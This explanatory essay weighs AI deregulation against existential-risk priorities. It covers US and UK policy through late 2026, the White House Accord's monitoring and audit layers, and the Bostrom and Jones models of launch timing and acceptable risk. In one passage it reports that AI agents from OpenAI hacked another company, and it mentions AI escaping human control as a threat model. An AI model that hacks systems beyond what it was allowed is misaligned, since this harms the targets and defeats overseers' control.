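# Whether governments should put AI deregulation or existential risk first

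## The two priorities and where governments stand

Governments influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, orders, spending and informal deals. Since 2023, much of the argument about AI policy has been over two demands. Some people want governments to remove rules that slow the technology, so that its economic and scientific gains arrive sooner. American supporters of this approach also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Others want governments to guard first against the chance that AI causes human extinction, either because systems more capable than people escape human control or because someone uses such systems to do enormous damage.

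Deciding whether to put AI deregulation or existential risk first is closer to a choice among eight policies than between two, because each demand covers several measures that a government could adopt separately. Some measures from opposite camps can also be combined fairly easily.

### What deregulation covers

Deregulation means repealing, delaying, narrowing or blocking rules on AI or on what it needs, such as electricity and data centres (warehouses of the chips that run AI systems).

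In the United States, the loudest fight is over state laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so states have written their own rules. The technology industry wants one national standard instead, to be achieved through preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. "Floor" preemption sets a federal minimum and overrides only weaker state laws, so developers in stricter states would still have to follow those states' rules. A politician who supports "preemption" can mean either. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers wanted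 a standard that companies could follow in all 50 states.

Deregulators also want to repeal or weaken application rules, which impose duties on those who use AI in areas such as hiring, lending, medicine and schools. Colorado passed a broad law of this kind in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a lighter replacement based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The change has little to do with extinction, because a rule about software that screens job applicants does almost nothing to make the next and most powerful model safer or more dangerous.

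Infrastructure is one of the three pillars of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website. Easier permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres don't change the rules on what an AI model may do, but they make compute (the chips and computing time that companies use to train and run models) cheaper. They therefore probably speed up capability indirectly. Someone worried about extinction could reasonably welcome the cheap electricity and dislike the larger training runs.

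### What putting existential risk first covers

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or very large damage short of extinction. Most AI laws in this area use the word "catastrophic" and define it with a number. California's 2025 statute on the most capable models, for instance, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, so evidence that a law lowers catastrophic risk is only partial evidence that it lowers existential risk. The two risks still overlap, because a company that can catch its model breaking into computers for a minor reason has a better chance of catching it doing so for a serious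 one.

Arguments about timing use the term "hazard rate" for the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% over a decade (0.99^10) and about 37% over a century. Small annual risks therefore matter a great deal if they last.

State risk is danger that builds up for as long as a technology is in use. Nuclear missiles on alert are a standard example, since two years of them carry roughly twice the danger of one. Transition risk is danger that people incur with each advance to a more powerful technology, however quickly they make it. Switching on the first AI system able to outwit its overseers is an example, and waiting a year beforehand would help only if somebody used the year to prepare. If today's world is full of state risk that better technology would end,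 safety is a reason to hurry. If the main danger lies in the transitions, hurrying removes none of it and may leave less time to prepare.

The policies that follow from a concern with existential risk range from modest to drastic. The modest ones include testing models and funding research, such as work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Trump administration made this agreement after spending the previous year attacking AI regulation.

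Frontier safety rules go further, placing duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These duties include safety plans, testing, audits and incident reports. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue, so a small firm selling a scheduling app is not covered. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would apply only to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

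Pacing goes further than such rules by deliberately slowing gains in AI capability to give safety work time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for it in an essay of 12 September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. A ban is the most drastic option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would permanently forbid "superintelligence", which they define as including any system able to match or exceed human cognitive performance.

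Whether the two priorities conflict depends on which policies a government chooses from each. Voluntary testing requires deregulators to give up almost nothing. A ban on superintelligence is incompatible with nearly everything they want for the frontier, though a government could still pair it with the repeal of hiring rules. Between these extremes, a legislature could consistently speed up permits, drop half its application rules and require outside audits of a handful of frontier developers, all in the same session. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would instead divide responsibility between levels of government, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handling child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

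The conflict between the two priorities is much narrower than the slogans suggest, but they still compete for time, money and political attention, and they conflict over any rule that delays the release of a powerful model.

### Three meanings of progress

"Progress" causes as much confusion as "deregulation". It can mean faster improvement in what the best AI systems can do. It can mean wider benefits for people alive today, such as better medical care, cheaper services or higher pay. Or it can mean how well humanity does over centuries, including whether it survives.

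AI can bring more near-term benefits without becoming more capable, and those benefits don't guarantee a good long-run outcome. If a regulator lets hospitals use an existing diagnostic tool, patients benefit but AI becomes no more capable. If the leading companies stopped training larger models for six months, capability would stall while businesses kept finding uses for the models they had. And if AI killed everyone in 2045, a superb 2030s would count for very little in the long run.

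President Trump's case for leaving the AI industry alone mostly fails to separate AI's capability from its present benefits. At the end of September 2026 he said AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and promised "unbelievable growth", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He may be right about both, but a more capable model raises living standards only once people use it, and neither claim settles anything about the long run. Advocates of a pause, by contrast, talk about the long-run future and say little about how a delay would harm people who are ill or poor now.

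### From safety summits to "winning the race"

In late 2023, governments focused on AI safety. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a government institute to test frontier models. The Biden administration also worked to build AI expertise in government and had made over 200 hires through its "AI Talent Surge" by July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

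Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, which ordered officials to find and undo policies that hindered American AI leadership. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

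Congress was less willing to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump then tried to get part of the same result without Congress through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast describes. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

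By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to preempt state laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these was a statute, so federal deregulation was further along in rhetoric than in law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, though courts may disagree with him about particular laws.

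Britain made a similar turn more quietly. The Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, then put them off. In January 2025 it published an "AI Opportunities Action Plan" aimed at growth. The next month it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke discuss the refusal alongside the government's "number one mission" of reviving a weak economy. The refusal alone is weak evidence that the government had changed its mind about extinction risk, because the declaration dealt largely with inclusion and sustainability, and British officials complained that it said too little about national security. The delay to binding rules is stronger evidence, although the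 institute continued to test frontier models.

### The White House Accord

AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company in the summer of 2026. By September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and Amodei had published his call for pacing. Trump replied on 14 September by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports.

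Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

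On paper, that resembles a set of frontier safety rules, but the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, how it is tested. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its text allows for the steps to become law later, but on the day of the signing Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

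Outside experts in NPR's report disagreed about the Accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves, given the recent hacking incidents. The companies had already taken or promised some of the Accord's steps, so it is hard to know how much it added.

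In late 2026, the meaning of "superintelligence" depends on who is using the word. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the Sanders bill and in most writing on existential risk, superintelligence has a much narrower meaning, a system that matches or surpasses human minds.

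In early October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan reported on 16 October that the group had begun work and had told AI companies to report incidents, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

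On 3 December officials met the signatories and settled dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce how they will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they do not create a penalty for breaking it. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

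### The 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, with control starting in January 2027. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three unaccounted for, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

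That seems likely, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and Democrats are four short. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, and they are well short of both. Frontier safety rules will therefore need some Republican votes if Trump signs them, and many more if he vetoes them. Some Republican votes are available. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, for example, co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation and co-sponsored a bill that would make developers keep a way of shutting their systems down.

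Democrats had not agreed on what they wanted either. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading proposals as of 4 December included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, while Sanders's ban went much further. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework. According to Associated Press' summary, the framework asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. That list does not include catastrophic risk, so a deal on those terms could pass without addressing the risk of extinction.

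Preemption is still the main point of disagreement. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released an outline under which the federal requirements would be a minimum and states could have stricter laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

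## Arguments about the value of speed and of survival

Everyone in the philosophical dispute agrees that delay and a higher risk of extinction are both bad, but they disagree about how much delay a given reduction in that risk is worth. On some premises, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, and on others it is worth about four months. Most of the difference comes from whose welfare people count and how long they expect the future to last.

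### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for speed and the best-known argument for survival in the same short paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumes that an advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and support huge numbers of people there, that their lives would be worth living, and that a good life counts for as much in the far future as it does now. If so, every year of delay in settling those systems means fewer good lives, because their stars burn fuel that nobody is there to use.

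Bostrom estimates how many lives are lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. He uses other writers' estimates that very advanced technology could get 10^42 computing operations a second from one star, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. One star could therefore run 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds, so that is about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

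He gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that simulated minds are people. If 10^10 biological humans lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favor building everything as fast as possible. Extinction would lose the whole future, whereas delay loses only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that anyone could realistically cause last for years or decades. He therefore considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

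He doesn't show the division, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let p be the chance of survival, T the length of the future and d the delay. Expected value is then proportional to p × (T − d), so raising p by Δ is worth any delay shorter than T × Δ / (p + Δ). If T is a billion years, raising the chance of survival from 89% to 90% is worth a delay of up to about 11 million years.

The number of people per star cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both sides. Someone who finds an estimate of 10^29 lives a second absurd can still accept the conclusion, as long as they think humanity could last a billion years.

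The argument depends more on its premise about time. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, but it doesn't hold at the rates economists often use. At 3% a year, a constant stream of benefits that lasts forever is worth only about 33 years of undiscounted benefits, and 1% of that is four months. Utilitarians mostly reject such discounting, since it makes suffering matter less merely because it happens later.

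The argument also shows less about policy than it first appears to. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. Supporters of almost any safety rule could claim that it does. So could supporters of almost any pro-growth measure, since a richer world might be slightly better at stopping pandemics or avoiding wars. The choice between policies then depends on whether each raises or lowers the risk, and nobody can measure effects that small.

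### The car and the 650-year future

Some of the strongest objections come from progress studies, a loose movement of economists and writers who want to understand why science and living standards improve and how to speed that up. Jason Crawford, one of its main writers, illustrated the disagreement in 2021 by imagining humanity in a car. Both sides think the trip is good and that faster is better if the car doesn't crash. Existential-risk researchers think the driver should get a better grip on the steering wheel before accelerating, and perhaps slow down. People in progress studies think the car is already slowing, and they care more about regaining speed than about steering.

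Crawford asked whether there was any sacrifice that existential-risk researchers would refuse to make. If faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, he argued, giving that up would be close to a global catastrophe in itself. He thought that doing so for a tiny cut in extinction risk amounted to "Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet in return for a minuscule chance of an astronomical reward, and a naive expected-value calculation implies that you should hand it over.

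This is a good objection to the one-in-a-billion version of Bostrom's argument. It is much weaker if the risk from AI is a few per cent and a policy could cut that risk noticeably, because people buy insurance against smaller risks.

He also worried that the demand for safety had no end point. If technology has to wait until humanity is wise enough, and no remaining risk is ever small enough, the wait never ends. Existential-risk researchers usually answer that they want "differential progress" rather than a general slowdown. This means speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines or tools for inspecting AI systems, and slowing dangerous ones. Crawford accepted that a short moratorium in one field can make sense, and mentioned gene safety as a precedent. The two camps are therefore closer on particular policies than the car analogy suggests. Their largest factual disagreement in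 2021 was about stagnation. Whether or not science as a whole is stagnating, the frontier of AI is not in 2026, when the heads of the leading companies are calling for it to slow down.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who helped to found progress studies, instead disputes how long the future will be. He thinks advanced civilisation may last only about 600 to 700 more years. Someone can accept that estimate and still give future people's interests full weight, so his disagreement with Bostrom need not be about ethics.

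A short future makes growth more valuable for two reasons. First, by the division above, a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth about six and a half years of delay when T is 650 years, down from ten million. Second, over billions of years a slow civilisation reaches the same technological limits as a fast one, only slightly later, but over 650 years it may never reach them. With compounding, an economy that grows at 3% a year for 650 years would end up about 570 times as rich as one that grows at 2%. No economy is likely to grow that steadily for so long, and welfare rises more slowly than income, but the gap would still be large.

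Even over Cowen's time horizon, a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points. That threshold would be somewhat higher if the lost months came at the end of the period, when people are richest.

The horizon also depends partly on policy. An expected future of 650 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.15% a year. If governments halved that rate, the expected future would double to 1,300 years, a bigger gain than most growth policies could offer. Cowen's figure supports putting growth first only if people can do little to reduce the hazard; otherwise, a short expected future is a reason to work on reducing it.

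The better argument for speed is that delay may itself be dangerous. The risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases adds up over time, and a safe superintelligence might end it. Economists, including Charles Jones and, in joint work, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, have built formal models of growth under extinction risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the accumulating background risk with the one-off risk of switching on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Waiting makes sense as long as safety improves faster than the background risk accumulates. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, another year's delay is worthwhile if that year's work lowers the risk from AGI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

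Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival doesn't have to want AI delayed forever. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

### Counting only people now alive

In 2003, Bostrom considered extinction from a "person-affecting" view of ethics, which holds that extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, not because others are never born. If nobody then alive would live to see space settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive at the time. Bostrom considered this loss roughly comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. But if technology might stop ageing within their lifetimes, developing it faster could save many of them. Someone with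 this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk that everyone dies at once.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyses the trade-off between speed and survival in detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could probably cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

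His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everybody, launching then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below 97%.

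That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year assumption. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

A more realistic choice is when to launch AGI. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date can be rearranged into a rule to launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). Here m0 is the yearly death rate before AGI (2.5%), m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (0.07%) and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. The rule is then to launch immediately if the risk starts at 5%, wait eight months if it starts at 20%, and wait a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

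The rule gives its strangest results when safety work is slow. If researchers remove only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under the rule is when there is still a 69% chance of killing everyone, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saves. If they remove half of the remaining risk each year, the best time is when that chance has fallen to about 3%.

Bostrom then adds refinements that lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In the case that starts at 20% risk with 10% yearly safety progress, discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. Assuming that life after AGI is twice as good removes the wait. Giving people's next ten years more weight than ten years in the distant future, as most people do, brings it back to 1.1 years. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less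 time to wait, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should want an earlier launch.

Bostrom's most policy-relevant recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a model with two phases, before anyone has built AGI and after it exists but before its full release. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away by default and the risk starts at 20%. If policymakers could set the pace of both phases, the best plan would be to get to AGI at once and then delay its full release by 1.3 years.

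Supporters of deregulation could use the first half of that slogan, and supporters of frontier safety rules could use the second. But rushing to AGI is much harder to justify if nobody pauses once it arrives. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals agreed to pause too or a government made them.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries, military projects could get an exemption, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The scenario assumes a burst of safety progress, in which researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and then 25% a year for another year. Nobody has been able to measure those rates, because no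 AGI exists yet.

### How critics replied

Many replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* were hostile, and the best challenged its premises. In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that real people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He also disliked the surgery analogy, because a patient normally decides whether to have the operation, while here a planner decides for everyone. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, which is a reason to move faster, and that he was examining one part of a plausible moral view without endorsing it as the whole.

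Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected more harshly that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also argued that governments plainly care about people who don't exist yet, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the living than on such plans, and often leave later generations with debt. Both seem right about governments, which care somewhat about future people but much less than about current voters.

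Some concern for future generations is enough to delay the best launch date by years in Bostrom's basic timing model. One commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case with 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. People would still expect to live about 1,008 more years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. This is the most useful criticism of the paper because it requires only a fairly ordinary concern for grandchildren and their descendants, not longtermist philosophy.

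The same commenter proposed a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance of killing everybody, and nearly anyone would refuse it. Bostrom replied that the model covered only life expectancy and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology continue.

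Several critics complained that the paper gives too little space to other ways of saving people who are now dying, such as research on ageing or narrower AI tools for medicine. Bostrom does model a fall in death rates before superintelligence is launched, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a longer wait. This supports some deregulation, because faster approval of medical AI or anti-ageing drugs would save people now and also weaken the case for hurrying the most dangerous systems.

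The paper also had defenders, one of whom wrote that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. The delay would do real harm if AI led to cures.

### Which premises decide the matter

The table shows how far the answer moves when the premises change. Each figure follows from the calculations above, with a low starting risk.

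| Whose welfare counts | Delay worth accepting to cut extinction risk by one percentage point |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone, for the next billion years | About 10 million years |
| Everyone, for the next 650 years | About 6.5 years |
| Everyone, forever, discounted at 3% a year | About 4 months |
| People now alive, if success means 1,400 more years of life | About 5 months |
| People now alive, if success means 60 more years of life | About 14 months |

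The first three rows treat the years of waiting as worthless, so they overstate the cost of delay.

Some safety rules can be justified even on the least favourable row. If cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth four months of delay, then a testing requirement that delays superintelligence by one month has to cut that risk by about a quarter of a point to be worthwhile. That is demanding if the total risk is 1%, but fairly easy if the risk is 20% and the tests work. An indefinite ban is much harder to defend on the lower rows, unless the risk is very high and safety work is making little progress.

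These calculations depend on numbers that philosophy can't supply, such as whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or 20%, how quickly safety work lowers it, and how large the background danger from other technologies is. In Bostrom's model, the risk worth accepting at launch ranges from 3% to 69% depending only on the speed of safety work. Philosophy also can't establish whether a given law would lower the risk, do nothing, or push the work to a less careful developer.

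## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Economists have studied the same trade-off by imagining a planner who wants people to be as well off as possible and controls a technology that could make everyone rich or kill them all. They then calculate how much risk the planner should take. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the resulting percentages deserve little trust. The models are more useful for showing which beliefs support developing the technology quickly and which support caution.

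### When to switch the AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard rate δ of killing everybody. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, keeps the sums easy by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

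e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

where u(c) is "utility", the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. Another year is therefore worthwhile as long as δ × u(c) is smaller than g × c × u′(c). Rearranging gives Jones's rule, which is to run the AI until

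v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is the best-grounded number in the model. Americans' choices about risk and pay suggest that a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth around $10 million, or about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

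Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year (g), five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year (δ). Then g/δ is 10, and the planner should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

A coefficient of 1 gives "log utility", in which doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. In that case, v rises by 4 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. Over those 40 years, a 1% hazard adds up to about a 33% chance of extinction, which the planner accepts in exchange for the 55-fold rise in consumption.

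With a coefficient of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, v equals 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner then switches the AI off, after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. A coefficient of 3 roughly halves both the time and the risk.

If the hazard rate is 2% a year, the growth rate divided by the hazard rate (g/δ) is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, at 6 times annual consumption, so the planner never turns the AI on, whichever risk-aversion coefficient applies. The cutoff is a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year (10% growth divided by 6). Even with log utility, a hazard rate of 1.5% would justify less than seven years of use. Nobody knows whether the true rate is nearer 1% or 2%, and Jones calls both values "completely made up".

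He also points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to accept the risk from AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A poor country and a rich one could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to use it.

### Why unlimited wealth may not be worth much

The gap between 33% and 4% arises from whether utility has an upper limit. With a coefficient of 2, a year's well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. That gives 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption goes to infinity. Since no amount of consumption could make life more than a sixth better than an average American life now, the gain justifies little risk of extinction. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk.

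Jones tests this with a second model, in which the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and all of the extinction risk comes at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
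| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In an economy that would otherwise not grow, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually provide roughly half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14, which is the 7.1%.

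Jones prefers a coefficient above 1, partly because log utility implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. That seems right to me as a reading of how people actually behave,

 since hardly anyone would accept a 90% chance of death for any sum of money. The ceiling itself might still move, though. New technology creates things that no fortune could buy before, such as medicines, so the best possible life in 1,000 years may be much better than the best possible life now.

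Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk with a coefficient of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and they are in the same unit as the years lost to extinction. After discounting, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more, which would justify a 25% risk even if nobody got richer. Bostrom's timing model gives high acceptable risks for the same reason.

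Caring more about the future can then lead the planner to accept more risk. In Jones's infinite-consumption case with a coefficient of 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. Part of that increase occurs because the population grows faster forever. In a version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

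For these figures, Jones assumes that the death rate would stay at today's level forever if people refused AI. If ordinary medicine, or narrower AI tools, could double lifespans a century later, people would lose much less by refusing, and the acceptable risk would fall. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table shows as acceptable.

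### Adding ordinary growth and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing once people switch the AI off. In Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, growth continues at 2% a year after the switch-off, and the danger is spread over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% hazard, the optimal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. People give up less by refusing AI when the economy would otherwise grow at an ordinary rate rather than stagnate.

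Houlden then looks at a six-month pause before people deploy an AI that brings 30% growth. He assumes safety work during the pause cuts the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it delays the growth. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

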